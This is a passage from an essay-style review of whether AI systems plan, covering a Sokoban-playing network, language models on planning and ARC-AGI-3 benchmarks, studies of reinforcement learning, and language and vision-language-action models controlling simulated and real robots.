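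In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, but they gave it a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

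Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to take the numbers for one square and predict which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

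The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search in computer science. Sometimes the network began a promising route, abandoned it when it proved impossible and built a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five moves before starting, its routes improved.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's memory. They built 200 levels that offered a short route and a long one, then inserted signals meaning "never go here" along the short route and a signal pointing down the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route 99 per cent of the time. In levels where the two routes were for a box, the network pushed it along the long route 81 per cent of the time. With random signals of similar strength, the figures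 were 28 and 4 per cent.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Parts of the network's memory each represent movement in one direction. The connections between them extend a route one square at a time, so they encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. If two good routes remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Cutting the connections responsible for this left both routes active.

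Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They regard the network as a real case of mesa-optimization, a kind of learned search for which humans are the standard example. Its learned objective differs slightly from its reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every move. The network favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it doesn't seem to measure length itself. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

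This is stronger evidence of planning than the recordings from rats, because researchers could see two complete routes compete and could change which one the network followed. The network also learned nothing from human writing, so it can't have picked up planning from authors with bodies, as any language model might have.

The result also counts against the idea that resets remove the reason to plan. The network could fail any number of puzzles and start again, but it still learned to plan. One likely reason is that the puzzles kept changing, so memorising the moves for one was little use in the next, and a stuck box could not be freed during an attempt. If so, mistakes can give a learner reason to plan without endangering it, as long as it can't undo them before the attempt ends. Training the same network on a version that allows pulling would test whether irreversible pushes were essential.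 Bush and colleagues leave open the influence of the environment's dynamics.

The network is still far from general planning, since its goal is always to put boxes on targets. Its grid-shaped memory is also unusually well suited to this task. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody knows whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

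A player also doesn't need to finish its plan before it moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban-playing networks of different depths that carry memory from one move to the next. A two-layer network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one, but caught up within a few moves.

### Plans written in one go

The Sokoban network can plan in only one game, whereas language models can attempt any problem that someone can describe to them. Until recently, though, they were bad at planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows how quickly this changed. Its May 2026 version covers 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban. Each task specifies the objects, the permitted actions, the starting situation and the goal. The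 models had to write out the whole plan without tools, and a program then checked it.

The researchers also ran three classical planners, programs with hand-written search methods, for up to 30 minutes per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| Model or planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
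| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

In the second version of each task, random strings replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive". This makes no difference to a classical planner but removes clues that a language model could take from ordinary writing. Every model that had solved any tasks did worse, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

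Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, for example by working out that a puzzle about moving things on a grid must be Sokoban, but it never recognised the other four. It lost seven tasks overall in each group. If it had relied on remembering familiar puzzles, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise.

Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. In the usual form of this training, a model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. It has to continue from its own mistakes, but nothing outside it responds until it has finished, so it gets less feedback than it would in the web shop. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the two models can't confirm it, because they are commercial models from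 different years and may differ in many other ways.

A valid plan does not always require a search. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers, which works for any starting arrangement. The models also did especially well in domains where the same few actions repeat. In Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 puzzles, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

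Even so, the models handled new goals in eight domains without retraining for each, and some of their plans ran to more than 200 steps. This is much closer to general planning than anything the Sokoban network does. The models also planned in an open loop, committing to the whole plan before any step had been tried. A system can therefore plan without feedback, even if it may need feedback to learn how.

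### Games without instructions

The planning tasks came with a complete list of rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then work out how to win. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who had no special experience with puzzles, and reports that people can solve every game.

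In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored far higher when it could keep more of what it had already worked out. At the maximum reasoning setting, it scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 98.6 per cent at the same setting in a custom set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With a different reasoning setting, its score in the custom set-up was 99.9 per cent.

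OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It mentions the custom set-up only for Astra, so 62.7 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare these with.

The number of actions matters more here than the score, because a patient player could solve many games by trial and error. In the custom set-up at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. The low counts are good evidence that Astra learned how each game worked and used that knowledge to choose its moves.

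Astra's notes support this. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of upcoming moves. In one note, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. A model's notes don't always reveal how it makes a decision, but in the standard set-up they were Astra's only means of carrying earlier discoveries forward.

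In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it made its world model explicit. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and the movements of the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

ARC-AGI-3 is still easier to act in than the physical world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the player can think for as long as it likes between turns, which a goat on a loose slope can't do. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of real life.

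Astra's success suggests that planning for new goals doesn't require a body. But Astra learned from human writing before it learned from rewards, and OpenAI attributes the model's abilities to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. We can't tell from the scores at which stage of training it learned to plan.

### What the reward adds to the text

In Sokoban, reinforcement learning produced planning in a network that began with no knowledge of the game. A language model has already been trained on many written plans before reinforcement learning starts, and some models already prepare for a rhyme before writing the line. Rewards may give such a model a new ability or only make it use an existing one more often.

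Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems on 5 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning, which gives it a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@128 of 99.9 per cent. If training makes it solve eight of the problems every time and the other two never, its pass@1 rises to 80 per cent because it is much more reliable, but its pass@128 falls to 80 per cent because it can solve fewer of the problems.

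Across mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 easy-looking mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

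They concluded that rewards had mostly taught the models to find solutions already within their reach. They suggested this was because the models answered in one go, and may have needed many rounds of interaction with an environment to generate new experience.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) tested that suggestion on a language model with a search tool. Some of the questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, including five that the base model had not solved, but it failed one that the base model had solved.

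Zhai and colleagues present this as an expansion of what the model can do, but the evidence is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about a fifth of the time. A model that solves a question once in 200 attempts on average would also fail all 64 attempts more often than not, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the five questions counted as gains.

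The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model, taught instead with expert demonstrations of the same training problems, solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The model trained by reward solved nine questions that the copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model learned something by acting for itself that the demonstrations had not taught it.

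This doesn't mean imitation is worse in general. Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model's reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The demonstrations in Zhai's experiment were built from annotations that marked the relevant facts, so they may have been poor examples of how to reason. Zhai and colleagues also found that most of the improvement from rewards came from how the model used the information it found. Little came from how it chose what to search for next, which is the part of the task that most resembles planning.

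The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would usually miss the solution. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will complete all ten about 60 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such training should count as creating a new ability, because the model can now follow paths that were absent before.

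In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could then solve games with more numbers than they had practised with, and found solutions with structures they had not seen in training. However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built new complex skills only in models that had already mastered the simple ones.

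Planning may be one of the harder abilities to add. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Qin and colleagues that separated planning from execution in mathematics. Rewards mainly made the models better at carrying out solutions to problems for which they could already find an approach, while weak planning blocked progress on unfamiliar ones.

Reinforcement learning can create planning from scratch, as it did in Sokoban, but in language models it seems mostly to strengthen and combine abilities learned in pretraining. Most of these studies used small models and short training, so they may understate what much more training can do.

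### Learning what an action will do

One possible reason why rewards add so little foresight is that they tell a model which actions worked without teaching it what those actions did. Lu and colleagues noticed that the missing information is already in the model's own attempts, because every command is followed by its result. They added a second loss for failing to predict that result:

L = L(reward) + λ × L(next observation)

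The second part is also text prediction, but the text describes what followed the model's own action, which records of other people's choices can't show. The weight λ is large when the model is failing and shrinks as it succeeds. The researchers also reduced the influence of unpredictable details, such as product codes, because memorizing them wouldn't help the model act.

In a text game about household chores, this raised a small model's success rate from 70 to 78 per cent, and a larger one's from 78 to 81. With a stronger reinforcement learning method, the gains shrank to about 3 points and 1 point respectively. In a simulated web shop, success rates rose by 3 to 9 points, depending on the model and method.

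The trained models don't write down any predictions before they act, so this isn't direct evidence of planning. Learning to predict consequences may simply have given them better habits, much as replay in a resting rat's brain might improve its next run through a maze.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to state its predictions before acting. They gave a small model examples of looking ahead, then trained it with rewards. It learned to write forecasts that were convincing but often wrong. To correct this, they first trained the model on a large collection of agents' records, into which they had inserted summaries of what happened next. They then trained it to write its own forecasts and rewarded it for accurate ones.

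Part of that reward depended on the model's stated confidence q, a number from 0 to 1:

reward = I − (q − I)²

I is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that is 90 per cent confident gets 0.99 for a success and −0.81 for a failure, so overconfidence is heavily penalised. The full training did better than the alternatives on search and mathematics tasks. The failure of the first attempt fits the view that a few examples and some rewards can bring out foresight a language model already has but cannot easily create it.

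*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) offers the most direct test. It trained a model that can produce both pictures and text on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes. The model learned to write a move, draw the board as it would look afterwards, and choose the next move from its own drawing. A second version learned from the same puzzles but wrote only the moves. Both then faced puzzles with four boxes and saw the real board only once every five moves. The version that drew solved 40 per cent of them, and the other solved 2 per cent.

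When the researchers replaced the model's drawings with blank grey images, success fell to 1 per cent. Replacing them with perfectly accurate pictures raised success only to 43 per cent, so the model's own drawings worked nearly as well.

Prediction was a poorer substitute for feedback in a game like Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. The model succeeded 84 per cent of the time when it saw the real board after every move, 37 per cent when it saw it every five moves, and 6 per cent when it saw only the starting board. When accurate predictions replaced the model's own in the five-move condition, success rose to 81 per cent, so most of the drop came from misjudging how the board would change. An animal escaping a predator likewise has reason to keep watching, because it may misjudge how the predator will move.

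The researchers then trained several versions further on three-box puzzles, rewarding them only for solving the puzzles. The version that wrote only moves improved on the practice puzzles, from almost no successes to about 15 per cent, but stayed near zero on separate test puzzles full of traps. The versions that drew outcomes improved on both, even when the test puzzles had four boxes. Rewards therefore improved planning much more when the model could already predict the results of its actions.

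Practice also changed how one version of the model planned. Its training examples had contained either a single plan or a comparison of two. After practice, it simulated one plan to the end and considered another only if the first failed. In the cases where the model went on to a second plan, the first had failed 32 per cent of the time before practice and every time afterwards. The model sometimes went on to a third plan, which none of its examples had contained.

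This model simulates two routes to their ends and acts on the better one, which nobody has yet shown a rat doing. But it learned how to do this from examples that people wrote, and learned from rewards only when it was worth the effort.

One test came closer to the physical world. The model had to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulation where the block slides and turns on contact. When it saw the actual scene every five moves, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the version without pictures. With accurate pictures, it would have succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

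## Language models on robots and what robot training adds

A sliding block stops soon after the pushing stops, but a walking robot falls over unless something keeps correcting its movements. Robots are therefore a harder test of planning that a model learned from text and digital tasks. If that planning works only when there is no body to control, it should fail when the model has to control a robot. Training on robots can also test whether acting through a body produces planning ability. If it does, the training should make a system better at planning in general, including on problems that involve no robot.

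### From joint forces to a joystick

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) used twelve language models to control several simulated robots, and tried some of the models on a real robot. The models, from Anthropic and four other companies, were general-purpose and could interpret pictures. The researchers connected them to the robots in different ways, some of which left more of the work to the models than others.

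At the lowest level, the model repeatedly sets the turning force on every joint and reads the sensors. The four-legged robot has 12 joints and the humanoid has 29. The model can also write a short program that sets the forces, or use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to set them. At the highest level, the model only sends a direction and speed to a gait, which is a walking policy that someone else has already trained to move the legs.

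| What the model does | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets joint forces, writes a program or trains a network | Humanoid | It never stood up from a collapsed position |
| Writes a control program | Four-legged robot | The best programs balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Moves the gripper step by step | Arm | 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Accepts or changes moves proposed by a trained policy | Arm | Far better than moving the gripper alone |
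| Steers a trained gait | Four-legged robot | The best score was 54 out of 100 |

Language models are much too slow to balance a robot themselves. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing takes about 83 decisions a second, whereas the models made between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers therefore paused the simulation each time a model had to choose the joint forces, so slowness doesn't explain the failures to stand up.

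People have a milder version of this problem, and their forward models compensate for delays of a few tenths of a second. Predicting five seconds ahead is much harder, and a falling robot hits the floor in less time than that. Leaving the fast decisions to a program or a gait controller is more practical, much as an animal's brain leaves many of them to the spinal cord.

The models also did badly at controlling an arm bolted to a bench, which can safely wait for its next command. They had to carry out kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, using camera images and force readings from the gripper. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 per cent). Newer models usually got further than older ones before failing, and were more likely to reach, touch and grasp the right object.

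The researchers added a cursor, a red cross that the model could move around the gripper camera's picture to check what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 to 16 in 50 attempts. The cursor didn't indicate what to do next, so the model must often have had a workable plan for the plate but lacked its precise location.

### Knowing the way but not the place

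Steering the four-legged robot is a better test of planning. Berman and colleagues set eleven tasks, including searching for a hidden ball, getting through a maze and returning to the start after all the landmarks had vanished. The scores combine complete successes with partial progress. The highest was 54 out of 100, which Mythos Preview reached only at its maximum reasoning setting.

The researchers tried several aids here too, and a compass helped every model they gave it to. The compass was just a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees. If the model commands a turn of 90 degrees but the robot turns only 80, and the error goes uncorrected, the robot will be about 1.7 metres from its expected position after another ten metres. Every later turn will also start from the wrong place. The compass gives the model the information it needs to correct its heading, but no information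 about which route to take.

A planner needs to know its current state as well as what its actions will do. Berman and colleagues think knowing the current state was the main difficulty. An animal keeps track of its position partly by using copies of its own motor commands. A language model could similarly work out its position in writing from its past commands, but most of these models seemed to rely on recent events. When the researchers deleted all but the first ten turns and the last six or twelve in the arm tasks, only one model did significantly worse.

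More reasoning made little difference to most models. That fits the same explanation, because thinking longer about a route doesn't reveal which way the robot is facing. Mythos Preview was an exception, with its navigation score rising from 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the maximum.

One task closely resembles the goat's problem at the rockfall. The robot can see its goal, but invisible walls block the direct path, so it has to find another way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent on this and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3 per cent. The model has to remember where it has already run into the walls, and losing track of its position may have caused some of these failures as well.

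In another task, the model had no camera. It saw an overhead map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write every command in advance, so the robot followed the plan in an open loop. Most models struggled at first and improved with practice, while Mythos Preview did well after a single example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence and "are not yet general planners".

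The result doesn't quite establish that. Gemini 3.1 Pro has written correct plans of more than 200 steps without any feedback, but the instructions it was given specified exactly what each action would do. In the corridor, a model has to estimate how far each command will move the robot. Small errors add up over a long course, so the model could have chosen the right route and still hit a wall. Even so, a good planner should have been able to improve its estimates over twenty practice runs.

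The models showed similar weaknesses on the real robot. None could steer it through one lap of an office corridor by sight. Some missed the turning, and others acted as if they had already taken it. In another test, where the target was a table, Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it.

### Better plans than fingers

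Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model gets five practice attempts at each task and keeps only the notes and programs it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, lighting and details of the task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

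Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Handling household objects was much harder for every model. Together, the models got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts and no laundry into the washing machine.

Loading a dishwasher with one dish takes little planning, so these failures probably come from a lack of physical skill. Another task is to find a checkmate in one move and play it with the robot's hand on a simulated board. This tests both sides of Wolpert's comparison between the grandmaster and the six-year-old, and the pattern of results still broadly supports him.

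The Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 新智元, describes a similar division in RoboColiseum, another simulated test. Four leading language models were better at following instructions and understanding space than policies built specially for robots, but all four lost to a specialised policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

RoboColiseum also removed parts of the control system to see what each contributed. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, the model's success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent. It also made more planning decisions, an average of 35.6 instead of 16.7, and took nearly an hour instead of half an hour. Such feedback seems to let a model work with less accurate predictions.

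They tested memory on four arrangements of a task in which the robot puts a block into a box. The complete system solved all four, and the version without history solved two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down. Four arrangements is a very small sample, but the robot behaved like the reflex goat, which turns back to the rocks each time it smells water. The models in the Anthropic test may have coped with deleted history because they kept their last few turns.

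### A mind that can borrow any body

In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Isola (2026) thinks such results are the start of a larger change, in which language models will use robots as they now use calculators and web browsers. A model in a data centre would receive a robot's sensor readings over the internet and send back commands. The same model could drive a car one minute and control a factory arm the next.

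Isola reviews three objections that researchers have made to this idea: language models were too slow, understood space poorly, and lacked a strong grasp of physical causes. He thinks newer models are starting to overcome all three, but concedes that they still perform far worse than systems built for a particular robot, that the delay between commands remains long, and that poor reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous.

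If Isola is right, the ability to plan can be largely independent of any particular body. A model with that ability could control an arm it was never trained on, but it would need either a description of what the arm can do or a chance to learn this by trying. The five practice attempts in the humanoid test roughly serve as that chance.

However, the newest models may have more experience of robots than people assume. Playground ranks systems for controlling robots, and its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the first two places. Because these models control robots by writing code, their robot skill used to follow their coding skill closely. Astra is now 382 points above what its coding scores would predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times higher than expected.

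Playground believes that AI companies have begun training these models specifically to use robots, but it can't confirm this from public results. If they have, Astra's 61 successes are poor evidence about planning learned without a body. The Anthropic experiments are less affected by this problem, but they used older and weaker models.

Astra is also slow and expensive on real machines. Playground reports that the best language model completes about one in ten tasks in an especially hard set with physical robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing.

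### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model moves a robot much faster, because it has learned the movements themselves. Its designers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. The network divides each camera picture into patches and converts them into lists of numbers, which it processes together with the words of an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove". For a typical arm, it must produce seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it.

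RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the range of each number describing a movement into 256 steps and treats each step as a token. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction in one movement, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The network learns to predict the next movement as a language model learns to predict the next word.

The company Physical Intelligence used a different method in its π0 model of 2024. Suppose half of the recorded experts reach to the left of a bottle and half to the right. A network that simply minimised its average error would reach down the middle and knock the bottle over. π0 avoids this with a technique called flow matching. During training, a program mixes each recorded movement A with random noise ε:

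x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network is given the mixture x and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. If A is 4 centimetres and ε is −2, the halfway mixture is 1 centimetre and the correct direction is +6. To act, the network starts from fresh noise and shifts it in the predicted direction in ten small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the resulting movement passes the bottle on the left or the right, but rarely hits it.

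π0 generates 50 movements at once, enough for a second on its faster robots. These robots carry out the first half and then look again. For half a second at a time, they act in an open loop.

The training data for such models consists mostly of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. This is imitation learning, so, as in text prediction, the network's mistakes during training don't affect the data it sees next. A vision-language-action model can therefore learn from real physics and control a body even though its own actions had no consequences during training. The evolutionary argument concerns embodiment during training rather than in use.

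This training doesn't require the model to compare alternatives, either. The model may learn a very large set of habits that respond to what the camera shows. Physical Intelligence added something closer to a plan in π0.5 (2025), which writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", before it generates the movements. In the company's tests, a version that had learned to predict subtasks but skipped that step when running the robot did nearly as well as the full model. More of the benefit therefore came from what the network learned about the structure of tasks during training than from stating a subtask before acting.

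### Letting robots live with their mistakes

Reinforcement learning adds the missing consequences. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, practised on real robots, and people sometimes took over to correct it. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before the task was complete. The estimate shows whether a stretch of movement helped:

A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken)

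Suppose a robot making espresso has an estimated 600 steps to go. If the estimate falls to 500 after 50 more steps, A is 50, so the robot has made faster progress than expected. If it fumbles the cup during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 620, A is −70. The company labelled each movement as better or worse than expected and trained the main network on both kinds. When it put the robot to work, it set the network to produce the better kind.

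Practice of this kind more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Training uses the estimate of remaining steps to improve the robot's habits, as replay might do in a resting rat. The robot doesn't use this prediction to compare two ways of holding the cup. This is model-free learning, so it shows how much a robot can improve by learning from delayed consequences without planning.

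Walking robots usually practise in simulation, where falls do no damage. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once, and in less than four minutes they had trained a policy that could walk on flat ground. The policy learned from its own feedback, from delayed consequences and from simulated physics, but its only goal was to match a commanded speed. There is no sign that such policies look ahead to choose routes, and their training gives them no routes to choose. Like the sea squirt larva, they suggest that a body creates pressure to plan only when its tasks require planning.

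### Simulators that robots learn for themselves

Engineers wrote the physics of those simulations by hand. A robot can also learn a simulator from experience, which gives it an explicit world model. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn in the real world without resetting it. Its program learned a world model and trained on the outcomes that model predicted. Within an hour, the robot could roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again.

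This robot learned quickly because it could use one real fall to generate many imagined ones. That matters for animals too, since they can't risk falling ten thousand times. But after training, the robot chose its movements with a learned policy and did not search through possible futures, so again a world model had served mainly to improve a habit.

V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, searches before it acts. The system first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of the scene. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a world model that predicts what each action will change. Given a picture of the goal, the robot used this model to predict the results of many sequences of movements. It chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the picture, made the first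 movement, looked again and repeated the search.

The robot could pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that had contributed none of its training data. This meets the report's definition of planning, and the robot can pursue new goals without being retrained for each one. Its planning is also quite limited. For tasks with several stages, people had to do the long-range planning by supplying a picture of each stage.

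V-JEPA 2 challenges the view that planning has to develop from an agent's own actions. The system was trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot movement, and people controlled the robots in the recordings. It still needed some recorded actions from physical robots, because video alone doesn't show which motor command causes which change. Its success suggests that a learner needs information about the effects of actions but can get it from records, as Lampinen's passive learner did.

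### A slow planner and a fast controller

Companies that want robots to do longer jobs often combine the two kinds of model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version. One model, ER 2, monitors the room, plans the steps of a task, and tracks the robot's progress. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the arms, hands and legs. If a step fails, ER 2 can have the robot try again. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

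The arrangement partly closes the speed gap by giving each model decisions it can make at its own pace. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) points out that a robot's reasoning also has to keep up with events around it. For example, a correct decision to stop pouring is useless if it comes after the glass has overflowed.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced an improved vision-language-action model in November. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports on its trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. An ER model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Google has not disclosed the number of attempts.

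The chief executive of the humanoid's maker said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably, and that its performance fell only slightly on the real production line. This result is useful to industry but is weak evidence of general planning. The robot did one kind of job, for which it had received extra training, and it could have done most of that job by well-trained habit.

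Berman and colleagues tested more directly what a planner adds to a controller by letting language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct would have done alone, because it interfered with movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview interfered more than some weaker models.

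The researchers then set three new tasks, at which MolmoAct by itself always failed. Several of the newer models now succeeded on some attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded on a significant share. Each model made only 36 attempts, but the pattern fits the theory that habit works best in familiar situations and planning in new ones.

In this case, though, the deliberation came from a language model that had no training on robots. The habit came from robot recordings, and it was the part that couldn't handle a new task.

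### Does robot training help elsewhere?

Training on robots carries over to other robots. According to Parada, the version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the new robot's shape and sensors are very different. The model has evidently learned something about handling objects that doesn't depend on one set of joints. But this skill could transfer between bodies without any improvement in planning.

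The claim about embodiment also predicts that training through a body should help with problems such as finding a route on a written map or scheduling deliveries. Very few controlled experiments have tested this. Most experiments have instead tested whether pictures and text from the web help robots, and they often do. Physical Intelligence found, for example, that leaving web data out of π0.5's training made the model worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects.

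In PaLM-E (2023), Danny Driess and colleagues at Google further trained language models of different sizes on a mixture of robot tasks, pictures and text. Afterwards, the smallest model had lost 87 per cent of its performance on language-generation tests, and the largest had lost 4 per cent. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so it may not have caused these losses. There was no general gain in language ability either, but the tests were not designed to measure planning.

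Commercial models offer only hints about whether robot skill improves planning in general. In Playground's figures, one recent version of Google's Gemini 4 averaged in the 84th percentile at coding, up from the 64th for another version, but its rating for controlling robots was only 70 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly at coding, while its robot rating rose by 317 points. Programming involves a good deal of planning, so if robot skill strongly improved general planning, we might expect coding and robot scores to rise together more reliably. But the companies changed many other things between versions, and a coding test measures much more than planning.

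A proper experiment would give three identical copies of one model the same amount of training. One copy would practise on a robot and learn from the results, another would watch recordings of the same robot doing the same things, and the third would practise on digital tasks with equally delayed rewards. The researchers would then test all three on planning problems with random names, like those Corrêa and colleagues used. If the first copy did best, acting through a body would have taught it something that neither watching nor digital practice did.

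It would also be useful to vary how much danger the robots face. Almost every robot in these studies has someone to pick it up, and most practise in simulations that restart after a fall. Even expensive training on real machines therefore lacks the danger that might most reward foresight. Engineers have good reason to leave it out, since a robot that could learn only by destroying itself would not be a useful product.

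### Language first, action second

Pezzulo and colleagues would object that all these systems acquire their abilities in the opposite order from evolution. A vision-language-action model learns words and pictures first, and then learns to attach movements to them. Evolution started with action, as does a child, who handles cups before learning the word "cup".

The order of training might matter because the network first forms concepts for describing the world, and later training can add movements but has to build on those concepts. A child who has lifted many pots knows them as things to grip, tip and drop, whereas a network trained only on captioned pictures may represent them mainly as things to recognise.

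An example from RoboColiseum fits this worry. A language model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. 新智元 concludes that such models lack people's physical common sense. However, when the researchers added an instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. So the model may have already learned what handles are for from the many texts that explain it, but failed to use this knowledge when choosing a grip.

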